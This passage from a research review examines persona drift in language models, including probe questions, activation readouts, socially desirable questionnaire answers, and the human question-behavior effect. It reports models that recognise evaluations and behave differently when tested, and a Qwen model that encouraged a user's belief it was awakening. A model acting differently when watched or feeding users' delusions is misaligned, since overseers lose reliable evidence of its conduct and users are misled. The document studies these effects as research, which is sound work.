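| Short reminder | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full persona text | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Behavior-specific instruction | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the texts could first have an effect. They leave out a steep early fall, and because of that fall even the third group ended well below its starting score of 26.6.

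The model saw each text for only one reply. The software then removed the text from the conversation but kept the student's reply. On the fixed schedule, the researchers inserted texts after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Conversations with the full persona text differed reliably from the untreated ones at the third, fifth and seventh ratings, but not at the fourth or sixth. The student came back into character after a reminder, then largely dropped out of it again within a few messages. The average score rose by 0.82 between two ratings with a full reminder in between, and fell by 5.19 between two without one. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep fall before the first reminder.

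This is a problem for using a probe to restore a persona, because a probe's main advantage is supposed to be that the answer stays in the transcript. In this study the in-character reply stayed there too, but it did little to keep the next replies in character. An explicit self-description might have a stronger effect than a reply that displays the traits, since "I lose track of what people are saying" applies to more situations than an anecdote about a missed deadline. Leins and colleagues didn't test this. The schedule also makes the reminders look more effective, because the last rating came straight after one.

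The short reminder resembles a probe more than the other texts do, because it refers to the persona without describing it, so the model must find the description in its system message. It slowed the decline, so referring to the persona can have some effect, but for the students with moderate traits the slowing was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The short reminder also tells the model to continue in character, which a question about its values doesn't do.

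The 87% reduction comes from the text that is least like a probe, because it named the missing behaviors and suggested how to show them in the current conversation. The separate model wrote these instructions from the same 18 symptoms that the raters scored, so they were partly tailored to the scoring, as Leins and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the effect is still a reason to doubt that the model drifts only because it forgets the description, since repeating the whole description helped much less than these instructions did.

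Leins and colleagues adapted their two simpler texts from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), who report that restating the user's goal at fixed turns reduced drift in simulated users. In that work, the drift also leveled off without intervention, whereas the students in the school conversations were still declining at the end. In conversations about a task, the other party's requests may keep reminding the model of its goal. Ding and colleagues had less success when they reinserted the original goal of a coding session, because the effect on probe answers faded. But a reminder seems to work best on the things it mentions, and the goal of a coding session doesn't include anything about whether the model has favorite languages, so there was little reason for it to help.

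### Steady answers and a possible brief return

A probe can be a useful reminder only if the model still answers it correctly after its conduct has drifted. In both papers by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the students' questionnaire answers stayed steady while their conduct drifted, which is good evidence that models often do answer correctly.

These answers have two possible explanations. The model may look up the description in its system message when a question calls for it, with no change in how it will behave next. Or the question may bring the persona back, so that the student really is more distractible for a reply or two, until the effect wears off as ordinary conversation resumes. Both would produce the same questionnaire scores. The school study used discarded probes, so the researchers had no replies after a probe to rate.

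The earlier of the two papers does not say whether the questionnaires stayed in the transcript. If they did, then by the last third of the conversation the transcript contained two that the model had filled in while in character, and its conduct still declined. That would be evidence against a lasting return to the persona, though there might still have been a brief one. If the questionnaires did not stay, the result is not evidence either way about whether a probe restores the persona.

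Ordinary questions about the student's life are not enough on their own to stop drift. In the study by Leins and colleagues, the friend asked open questions about lectures and homework throughout, and the untreated students still drifted. The fixed questions that kept conduct nearly constant in the school study were about specific situations, and a question such as "What matters most to you?" is much less specific.

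### What happens with a bare question

None of these studies measured what a model did after a bare question about its persona. Kocielnik and colleagues left a personality questionnaire in the conversation and found less sycophancy afterwards, but they gave it at the start, before any drift had occurred.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports the closest test. It began with a fault in Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's persona text only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the model had the conversation history, but its only system message was the underlying tool's general one. After some automatic status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else and told its user that it could not message him on Discord, even though they were using Discord at the time.

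Fraile Navarro ran 40 sessions to reproduce the fault. The agent failed in 37 of them, for instance by talking about Paul as another person or by not recognizing that a human was addressing it. It never failed in 20 sessions where the software sent the persona text on every turn. He then contradicted the failing agents, as the original user had done, and 13 of the 37 went back to ordinary conversation.

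To see whether Paul had really returned, the researcher asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way a neutral question, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona text. (He chose this way of sorting the answers after coders disagreed about the original categories, which gave a similar result of 0 out of 18 against 15 out of 17.) In another experiment, where the user's message did not mention Paul's name, all ten agents without the persona text replied normally, then said they were Claude when he asked who they were.

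So the question did not recover a persona that the agents could still have inferred from the conversation history, but putting the persona text back restored it in all ten sessions. The question faced a harder test here than a probe would in Marta's conversation, where the system message still describes her. The test also covered only one model in one piece of software. Fraile Navarro does not report how the agents behaved afterward, so nobody knows whether answering "I'm Claude" made them act less like Paul.

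The simulated students described themselves correctly but behaved out of character, while the recovered agents chatted normally but gave the wrong name. The system message may explain this difference, since it still described the persona for the students but no longer did for the agents. Answers to probes seem to depend heavily on the system message, while conduct seems to depend more on the recent conversation. If so, a probe is most likely to restore a persona when the operator has kept a description of it in the system message.

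Default personas are often less well protected. A system message for a coding assistant rarely specifies whether the assistant has favorite languages. When Ding and colleagues asked their drifted models about preferences, the models gave drifted answers. If the researchers had left those probes in the session, the most recent statement about the assistant's character would have been that it loves Python. Asking "Who are you?" would have been safer, because the models answered that question much as before, but an answer like "I'm an AI assistant" gives little guidance on how to behave.

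A reminder can go wrong in the same way if a model writes it. In *AI YOU Town*, a system of simulated personal "twins" (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites each twin's persona description every ten turns, using the previous description and the recent dialogue. The new description can include new beliefs and commitments, but it could also include drift, since an out-of-character remark and a sincere change of mind may look the same in a transcript. Lin and colleagues guard against this by giving the model fixed limits on the twin's traits, a check that an answer to a probe doesn't have.

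### One pull with different content

Anchoring and re-grounding seem to make opposite predictions, because one keeps a persona where it is and the other moves it back. But a single mechanism could do both. Suppose a self-description in the transcript pulls later conduct towards whatever it describes:

c = (1 − w)d + w·a

Here d is what the model would have done without the probe, a is the conduct its answer describes, w is the strength of the pull, and c is what the model actually does. Let Marta's conduct be the number of faults she names in a paragraph with five, and w be ¼.

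At turn 16, she would name one fault if nobody had asked her anything. If she had said at turn 5 that she names every fault, she would now name ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2. This is anchoring, because the early answer kept her from drifting as far. If the researcher first asked at turn 15 and she gave the same answer, the same calculation would give two faults, but this would look like re-grounding because her editing had been softer a moment earlier.

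Suppose that at turn 15 Marta describes the editor she has become, who mentions one fault and is kind about the rest. Her answer matches how she is already behaving, so nothing changes at turn 16. By turn 20 the user has cheered up and asks her to be tough. Without the probe, she would name four faults. With it, she names ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 3.25. The late answer has preserved some of the drift, making it slightly harder for a researcher to bring the old Marta back.

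On this account, the effect of a probe depends on when the researcher asks and whether the answer still matches the starting persona. This also explains why reminders have more reliable effects than would be expected from questions: the researcher chooses a, and usually chooses the starting persona. The model is very simple, though, and assumes that w is above zero. There is reason to doubt this assumption for answers about values, because in the sycophancy results from Kocielnik and colleagues, differences in the models' stated intentions did not correspond to differences in their conduct.

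Re-grounding could still be a separate mechanism if the question itself makes the model draw on its system message again, as the short reminder in the study by Leins and colleagues may have done. Marta's editing would then get stricter even after a vague or mistaken answer. If the effect comes from the answer, a mistaken one should make her editing worse. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by writing her answer for her.

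## The view that a probe disturbs what it measures

If researchers wrote Marta's answer for her, the model would still have read the question, which changes its activations before an answer begins. Any new text does this. The displacement view also holds that the answer reflects the model's state after the question, and that this state may be a poor guide to the earlier one.

If so, discarding the probe doesn't solve the problem, because the recorded answer still comes from a model that has just read the question.

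### How an activation readout works

Martorell and Bianchi posted *Don't Ask* in March 2026 and later revised it. To compare a model's state before and after a question, they needed a measure that did not involve asking, so they built activation readouts for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

For wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi gave a model a system message telling it to be profoundly sad and asked it 20 neutral questions, such as "What is photosynthesis, in simple terms?" They then asked the same questions with a system message telling it to be happy. They averaged the activations over each set of replies and calculated a direction from the difference:

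v ∝ (h₊ − h₋) / σ²

Here h₊ is the average for the happy replies, h₋ is the average for the sad ones, and σ² is the variance within the two sets. The calculation treats each number in the activations separately, and dividing by the variance stops a few erratic numbers from dominating the result. The readout for any later token is s = h · v, the sum of the token's activations after each is multiplied by the matching number in v.

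Suppose a token had only two activations, which averaged (6, 2) in happy replies and (2, 2) in sad ones, with equal variances. Only the first average differs, so the direction is (1, 0). A later token with activations (5, 9) would score 5 along this direction, closer to the happy average of 6 than to the sad average of 2. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

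Martorell and Bianchi checked that the readouts were related to the states they were named after. While a model was replying, they added each direction to its activations or subtracted it, then had another model judge which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. The judge chose the intended reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state. This makes the readouts a reasonable measure of how a reply sounds. The researchers acknowledge that the readouts may measure the feeling a reply expresses rather than a state that exists apart from the conversation.

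### What a rating question did

The study covered eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model a separate probe question about each state, such as "Hey, could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", and told it to output only the number. They discarded each probe and its answer before the conversation continued.

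They took one readout at the token where the model began its answer to the question. For comparison, they took another in the original conversation, where the model began its reply to the user's real next message. The shift is

shift = (average readout after the question − average readout after the real message) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the readouts after the real message. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the median size of the shift was 3.1 standard deviations.

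A third readout, averaged over the reply before the question, tracked each state through the conversation. These are the averages for the eight models:

| State | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 | Change in readout before the question, turn 1 to 10 | Shift after the rating question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | −2.8 SD |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | −5.3 SD |
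| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | −1.1 SD |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | +3.0 SD |

As the models talked, the readouts of happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose, so a researcher who relied on the ratings would conclude that all three had increased.

The ratings matched the readouts better once the model had read the question. In the combinations where higher readouts reliably went with higher ratings, readouts taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for those taken after it. These averages cover different combinations (13 before the question and 19 after), but the difference remains across all 32, at 1.0% and 8.4%.

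Martorell and Bianchi also shifted the activations directly to test whether the ratings would change. Shifting them along the readout's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. In one small Llama model, they varied the timing of the shift. Shifting the activations only before the question barely affected the rating, except for focus, although it moved the readout enormously. Shifting them from the question onward produced most or all of the full effect. That model seems to have based its rating on its state after reading the question, not on its state during the earlier reply.

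### Whether the question changed the state

A lower happiness readout after a model is asked how happy it is may not mean that the question made it less happy. When Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate the length of their last reply, the readouts shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, the same as when they asked about happiness. Questions about the reply's formality and the user's mood had similar effects. On average, all the questions shifted each readout in the same direction.

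All of these questions ended with the same instruction to output only a number, which could explain much of the shift. The system message used to produce bored replies told the model to "keep responses minimal", while the one for interested replies told it to elaborate. The message for impulsive replies asked for minimal deliberation. These readouts may therefore indicate boredom and impulsiveness whenever the model is about to write a single digit, whatever the question. Consistent with this, the interest readout shifted most. Readouts at the start of a message also tended to correlate with readouts over the rest of it, so they probably depend partly on the kind of reply that is coming. Martorell and Bianchi note that other formats might give different results. A probe that lets the model answer in a sentence might shift the readouts much less.

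The readout may also match the rating more closely after the question because the model produces the rating from the same activations, so part of the readout may be the rating itself. A model about to write "8" for happiness could have activations that lean towards "happy" because of that answer. The match was much weaker when the researchers compared the happiness rating with a readout taken after the question about length, as expected if this explanation is right.

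The evidence that these ratings are poor measures of an earlier state is stronger than the evidence that the question disturbed that state. The weak match before the question and the opposite trends over ten turns don't depend on the later readout. A rating can be a poor measure without any disturbance, for instance if the model bases it on the general tone of the conversation. Two results suggest that this happens. The models' ratings of their own state were linked almost as strongly to their ratings of the user's state as to their ratings of how "the assistant" seemed. A rating was linked more closely to its own readout than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

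The study also does not establish how long the shift lasts, because the researchers discarded every probe and no later reply could show its effect. The shift was slightly smaller in larger models. However, the largest model had only 27 billion weights and all eight ran at reduced numerical precision, so this trend is a weak basis for predictions about the leading models of 2026.

The states were also moods rather than identities or values. A model asked how happy it is has no obvious place to look up the answer, whereas Marta can find her priorities in her system message. Her answer could therefore stay the same even if the question changed some of her activations a lot.

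### Messages that move a model off its default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) deals more directly with identity. Its readout compares a model's activations when it answers normally with those when it plays other characters, from consultants to ghosts. A high score means the model is close to its default assistant persona.

The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. Scores fell most when the users discussed AI self-awareness or confided emotional problems. The researchers grouped about 15,000 user messages by meaning to find out which ones came before low scores.

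Scores were lowest after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or demanded to know what its experience was like. One user accused the model of "still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". Scores were also low after emotional confessions and requests for writing in a distinctive voice. They were highest after well-defined tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and how-to questions.

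The meaning of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the score of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from one reply to the next. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If they are right, a shift caused by a probe kept in the conversation should mostly disappear once the user returns to ordinary work. But a message about machine consciousness usually follows others on the same subject, so some of the apparent effect of the latest message may come from the earlier ones.

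One example suggests that earlier turns do have an effect. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its score dropped. It fell when the user asked "What is your background?" and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After several explanations, the score returned to the assistant's usual range. Qwen had consistently answered the user's unethical requests until then, but it now refused one about a fake passport in half the runs.

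Qwen's position on the axis also seems to affect its behavior directly. In another conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and Qwen ended up encouraging the belief. When the researchers replayed the user's messages while keeping the score from falling below its usual range, Qwen hedged instead. So a question that moved the score far enough could change what a model does, at least until something moved the score back.

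### Whether one identity question is enough

A single "Who are you?" is unlike the messages that came before the lowest scores, because it doesn't reject an earlier answer or demand a description of inner experience, and a model can answer it in a sentence. In another test from *The Assistant Axis*, a system message cast Qwen as a debugger, and when the researchers asked its name, it said "Qwen". They had chosen roles in which models usually still identify themselves as an AI, so Qwen might have answered differently if it had been cast as a ghost.

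Probes about a model's inner states seem more likely to move it off its default persona than probes about its name or role. "What do you value?" calls for more reflection than "Who are you?", and asking whether the model ever feels lonely comes closer still to demanding an account of its experience. Repeated questions could also increase the effect, especially if the researcher challenges each answer.

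The question about Qwen's background is the closest example of a short identity probe, and Qwen's score did fall. But Qwen was already playing a criminal and had to invent a past to answer. The score falls as a model moves away from the default assistant, so an answer in character from Marta might lower it too. If a researcher is testing whether the Marta persona has persisted, that fall could mean the persona is returning. It is a disturbance only if the researcher is studying the default assistant.

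A probe might even push a model towards its default persona, as a scripted exchange about unit conversions did in the study by Ding and colleagues. *The Assistant Axis* did not test the effect of inserting a single identity question into a coding conversation, so its size and direction are unknown.

### Answers to a recognizable test

A probe could also change an answer by revealing that someone is testing the model. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items. They started a new conversation for each batch, so the model could not see its answers to earlier batches.

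The models described themselves in more socially desirable ways when the prompt contained more items. GPT-4 rated itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable when it answered 20 items together than when it answered them one at a time. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its scores on the five traits moved by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Other models changed less. Claude 3 Opus's scores moved by 0.62 standard deviations and Llama 2's by 0.18 when the number of items rose from one to ten.

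Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to models recognizing the test. Given five items from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source more than 90% of the time. A further test on GPT-4 supports this explanation well. When the researchers told it that it was filling in a personality survey, its answer to even a single item became more desirable, by about as much as when they gave it five items together.

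Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that models "catch on". In the same interview, Salecha compared the result to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extroversion after five questions. The published increase was smaller. GPT-4's extroversion score rose by 0.89 standard deviations with 20 items, which would move an average person to about the 81st percentile.

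The answers to single items also may not have been the honest ones. GPT-4's averages were between 2.87 and 3.64, near the middle of the scale. A model may choose a middle option when nothing in the prompt shows what the question is for. More items, or a label, could then prompt it to describe the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. That description would be socially desirable, but it might also be a fair account of how the model usually behaves.

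Either explanation could cause problems in a drift study. Suppose a researcher asks Marta one question about her values every three turns and leaves each in the transcript. By the fifth, she can see five similar questions and may recognize a test. If her answers become more flattering, the researcher could mistake this for persona drift. With discarded probes, each copy of the conversation contains only one question, so no pattern builds up. A full questionnaire would still be recognizable as a test, but about equally so each time, so comparisons between turns would be safer to rely on than the scores themselves. Applying the finding to drift studies is a guess, since Salecha and colleagues put their items together in one prompt rather than spreading them through a conversation.

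### Evidence from newer models

O'Malley (2026) closely repeated the experiment in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, using health questionnaires instead of personality items. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 in April 2025. The models had to answer as a random member of the public. They saw each question in a separate conversation in one condition and the whole questionnaire at once in the other. Each model completed every questionnaire 100 times in each condition.

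In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the answers became healthier when the questions came together. The ranges below cover the average scores of the models in each row:

| Questionnaire | Questions asked separately | Questions asked together | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, out of 21 | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | About 3 |
| Depression, out of 27 | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | About 3 |
| Alcohol use, o1 models | 11.7–13.1 | 7.2–10.3 | 3.8 |
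| Alcohol use, GPT-4o models | 2.5–3.0 | 2.7–5.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle, out of 100 | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o's answers hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the questions.

O'Malley acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of grouping the questions. This problem is more serious because in all 14 comparisons where the answers became healthier, they also moved closer to the average for real people. The models were asked to impersonate an ordinary person, and most people aren't severely anxious, so seeing the whole questionnaire may have helped them do it. O'Malley did not test the models against the human averages, which come from particular populations, but the results fit a gain in realism as well as they fit a bias toward answers that look good.

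Grouping questions has therefore also made answers more desirable in models newer than GPT-4. But all four models came from one company and were old by late 2026. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports scores for a more recent model, GPT-5, which rated itself as more conscientious, open and agreeable and less neurotic than the human average. It rated itself slightly below average on extraversion, where a model biased toward desirable answers on every trait would probably have scored higher. These scores come from a single questionnaire, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would answer differently with fewer items. It is still unclear whether the 2024 effect persists in the leading models of 2026.

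Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, asked nine models to answer a personality questionnaire honestly and then to answer it so as to make the best possible impression. The models played 50 personas whose personality scores the researchers had set in advance. On ordinary rating scales, the gap between honest and flattering answers was consistently large. The models could evidently tell which answers look good and give them on request, which is different from shifting towards those answers without being told to.

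As a partial remedy, Okada and colleagues paired equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which one described the persona better. This made the gap much smaller, and the answers still reflected the assigned personalities fairly well. Instead of asking Marta to rate her frankness alone, a researcher could ask whether frankness or patience matters more to her, provided both sound equally admirable. She would have less opportunity to flatter herself, though the question could still shift her activations.

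### Recognition and later conduct

If a retained probe reveals that the model is being tested, the model may also behave differently afterward. Martorell and Bianchi cite several papers from 2025 on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues found that models often recognize evaluations. Abdelnabi and Salem found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, appear to detect evaluations and change their behavior. They also found signs of this recognition in the models' activations and altered it there, as did Nguyen and colleagues.

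Suppose Marta takes the question at turn 15 as a sign that someone is grading her. She might then edit more strictly because she expects an examiner to read her work. This would look like re-grounding, but a grammar quiz that didn't mention her values might have the same effect. Recognizing a test could also explain why a personality questionnaire reduced sycophancy so much in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, even though the answers barely predicted the models' behavior. Filling in 44 items about oneself strongly suggests a test, but the study did not measure whether the models recognized it as one.

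A model may also detect signs of a test before it sees a probe. In many of these experiments, another model plays the user, and its messages may look artificial from the first turn. The probe would then add little evidence of a test, and the experiment would underestimate how much the same question changes a conversation with a real person.

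## Whether asking people a question changes what they do

None of the experiments on models compared how a model behaves after a single question about its identity with how it behaves in the same conversation without the question. Psychologists and marketing researchers have made this kind of comparison with people for more than 40 years, in research on the question-behavior effect. They ask one group whether they will do something, don't ask a similar group, and record what both groups do. Nearly all of this research is about specific acts, such as voting, flossing or buying a car. There is less evidence on the effect of asking people who they are, and it has held up less well.

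### Predictions that change what they predict

In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted they would. When they later received a real request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction.

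The 49% prediction was 45 percentage points too high for people who hadn't been asked to predict what they would do, but only 18 points too high for those who had, because making the prediction changed what they did. Sherman called such errors self-erasing for this reason. A researcher who followed up only the people who had made predictions would have found them somewhat optimistic, and would have greatly overestimated how many people would agree if they hadn't been asked for a prediction.

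In Sherman's experiment, people agreed to collect money, which is easier than collecting it. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, looked for the same effect in official records. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they phoned 60 registered student voters and checked that they knew where and when to vote. They then asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. County records confirmed that 81% of them voted, compared with 57% of the other 28.

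The result is weaker than it looks, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after a standard correction for small samples. A companion study of 62 students found a gap of only about 10 percentage points in voter registration, which could easily be due to chance. The callers also asked everyone who expected to vote what their main reason was, so the experiment did not test the effect of only asking people whether they expected to vote.

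*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) had a much larger sample. It compared the purchases of people who had answered a survey question about their intention to buy with those of people who had not. The car data came from a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people. Asking people once about their intentions raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. The change is small in absolute terms, because few people buy a car in any six months. If 20 people in every 1,000 would have bought one anyway, a 35% rise would make that 27.

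People who had little intention of buying, however, became less likely to buy the more often they answered. Both effects were smaller among people who already had experience with the product. Morwitz and colleagues had expected repeated questions to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. If questions do this, an average across everybody can hide much of their influence, because increases in some people's behavior offset decreases in others'.

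### The size of the average effect

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests with about 55,000 participants. They expressed each result as a standardized difference:

d = (average behavior after a question − average behavior without one) / SD

The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30. The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another.

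*The question–behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) covered only randomized trials on health-related behavior and found an effect of 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) across 33 trials. Wood and colleagues found a larger effect for health behaviors, 0.29, so the focus on health alone does not explain the lower estimate. But the two reviews defined health behavior differently. Wood and colleagues put risky behavior, such as drug use, in a separate group and found no effect there (−0.05), whereas about a third of the studies in the Rodrigues review concerned drinking or sex. Rodrigues and colleagues also included questionnaires about what people already did, as well as what they planned to do.

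*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added ten newer trials to those 33. The estimate, now based on about 104,000 people, fell to 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09).

These numbers are easier to judge as percentages. For a behavior that people either do or don't do, a standard conversion is

odds with the question = odds without it × e^(1.81d)

A d of 0.09 multiplies the odds by about 1.18. If half of a group would go for a health check without being asked the question, the odds of going are 1 to 1. Asking raises them to 1.18 to 1, so attendance rises from 50% to 54%, or about one extra person in 25. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates.

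| Estimate | d | If 50% would act anyway | If 20% would act anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 0.24 | 60.7% | 27.9% |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 56.8% | 24.7% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 0.09 | 54.1% | 22.7% |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 0.06 | 52.7% | 21.8% |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials | −0.02 | 49.1% | 19.4% |

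An extra four people in every hundred would be worthwhile for a health service that can send a questionnaire for the cost of postage, but the effect is small enough to be fairly reassuring to a researcher who worries that a survey has changed the behavior it was meant to measure.

### Why the estimates fell

A small experiment can detect only a large effect. With 30 people in each group, as in the voting study, a difference normally has to reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.09 standard deviations, every significant result from a study of that size overestimates it at least fivefold. Detecting an effect that small reliably takes about 1,900 people in each group.

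Overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out if journals published every result, but researchers and journals tend to favor significant findings, so the overestimates are more likely to be published. All three reviews found signs of this publication bias, with small studies reporting larger effects than big ones. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 tests were missing, and adding estimated results for them lowered the average effect from 0.24 to 0.15.

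Preregistering a trial makes it harder for researchers to switch to a more favorable outcome or quietly drop a trial that finds nothing, because the planned outcome and methods are on public record before they collect the data. Only one of the 41 studies that Rodrigues and colleagues found had a preregistered protocol. In the 2020 review, six of the 43 trials did. Their estimated effect was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 for the other 37.

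Miles and colleagues still conclude that the effect is probably genuine, "albeit small and inconsistently found". The 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, judged on matters such as how participants were assigned to groups, support this conclusion, with an effect of 0.07. The six preregistered trials also differed widely, covering cancer screening, organ donation, health checks, drinking and sexual behavior, and a single trial on bowel cancer screening supplied two-thirds of their participants.

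Two of the six, including that one, asked people how much they would regret not acting. That is a weak reason to discount the preregistered trials. Wood and colleagues found a smaller effect in tests with such questions (0.08) than in tests without them (0.26), and suggest that people may resent the questions as manipulative. But the difference disappeared when Wood and colleagues took other features of the tests into account. For health behavior, the true average is probably between zero and 0.1.

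The effect also seems to fade. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects when more time passed between the question and the behavior, and Rodrigues and colleagues found only one trial with an effect that lasted 12 months. The average effect was 0.38 in laboratory tests and 0.17 in field tests, but researchers measured the behavior immediately after the question in 91% of the laboratory tests and only 4% of the field tests. The larger laboratory effect might come from the shorter delay, or from participants trying to do what the experimenter seems to want.

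Rodrigues and colleagues found that longer or more frequent questioning had no greater effect. Wood and colleagues found no link between the number of questions and the size of the effect, though most of their tests asked only one question about intentions or predictions.

### Four explanations

The most studied explanation is attitude accessibility. A question about flossing brings a person's opinion of flossing to mind, and the opinion then stays easy to recall for a while and guides whether the person flosses. A question should therefore make people who like the behavior do it more and people who dislike it do it less. In 2004, Morwitz and Fitzsimons found that a general question about buying candy made people more likely to choose the candy bars they already liked and less likely to choose those they disliked.

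Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions conflict. On this account, a question about recycling reminds people that they ought to recycle and often haven't, so they recycle next time to relieve the discomfort.

Sherman suggested that the effect comes from mental simulation. To predict whether they will collect for charity, he proposed, people imagine themselves doing it and think of reasons why they would, and they remember the imagined scene when somebody makes the request. *When Questions Change Behavior* (Levav and Fitzsimons, 2006) supported this with three experiments in which questions changed behavior when the behavior was easy to imagine.

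Processing fluency is a similar explanation, but the key step comes later, when the person makes the decision. Someone who has already thought about buying a certain ice cream finds the decision easier in the shop and mistakes that ease for a wish to buy it. Janiszewski and Chandon (2007) found that a question about one unfamiliar brand of ice cream affected behavior, while questions about two brands or about ice cream in general did not.

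Few studies measured any of these processes directly, so Wood and colleagues rated each test on features that should matter if a given explanation is right. They then checked whether tests that rated higher on a feature had found bigger effects.

To measure attitude accessibility, they combined how favorably participants probably viewed the behavior with the share who had answered the question. Higher scores went with slightly bigger effects, but the scores explained almost none of the variation between tests, and the link disappeared once the analysis included other features. The evidence for dissonance was weaker still, because the discomfort that raters expected participants to feel was not reliably related to the size of the effect. Questions also changed consumer purchases (0.34) more than helpful acts such as giving blood (0.19). Dissonance doesn't easily explain this difference, since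 few people feel guilty about not buying something like a chocolate bar.

If mental simulation explains the effect, the effect should be larger when the behavior is easy to picture. Wood and colleagues instead found smaller effects where they rated the behavior easier to picture, though this link also disappeared in the fuller analysis. Their rating was based on whether a question's wording matched people's likely attitude, which is only an indirect measure of how easily people could picture the behavior. The processing fluency explanation predicts larger effects when the question closely matches the later behavior, but they found no sign of this.

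This was not a strong test of any of the four, because the ratings were informed guesses about participants the raters had never met, and the features overlapped so much that they were hard to separate. In *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016) reviewed 104 studies, including unpublished ones, and reported varying support for four broad groups of explanations. For example, people who adjust their behavior less to suit their audience show a stronger question-behavior effect, which fits dissonance because inconsistency should bother them more. The researchers also point out that several processes may operate together.

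Wood and colleagues did find larger effects for socially desirable, low-risk behavior, for very easy behavior, and among students. These findings help explain when the effect occurs more than why. A question seems most likely to help when people already approve of an act and can do it easily. Greenwald's student voters fit this description well, since they were already registered, all said they would vote, and only had to turn up the next day.

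### When the question creates the attitude

Three of these explanations assume that people already have the attitude, standard or inclination that a question affects. In *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement on Belief, Attitude, Intention, and Behavior* (1988), Feldman and Lynch argued that people often have no opinion until a survey question prompts them to form one. If a customer has never thought about whether she will use an online grocer again, she works out an answer when asked. That answer is then easier to recall than the scattered impressions behind it. If it also seems relevant to a later question or decision, she relies on it instead of thinking the matter through again.

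The survey then appears more accurate than it is. Her stated intention predicts her next order, and a researcher takes this as evidence that the survey measured an intention she already had, even though answering the survey helped form it. Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity. It is the closest human counterpart to anchoring, because the effect depends on the answer a person gives.

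Self-generated validity can occur without changing average behavior. Suppose that half of a shop's customers lean towards returning and half lean against it. Without a survey, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second return. With a survey, customers act on their leanings more consistently, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second return. Either way, half of all customers return, so the question-behavior effect, measured as a difference in averages, is zero. But the survey changes what 10% of the customers do, and it raises the correlation between leaning and behavior from 0.2 to 0.4.

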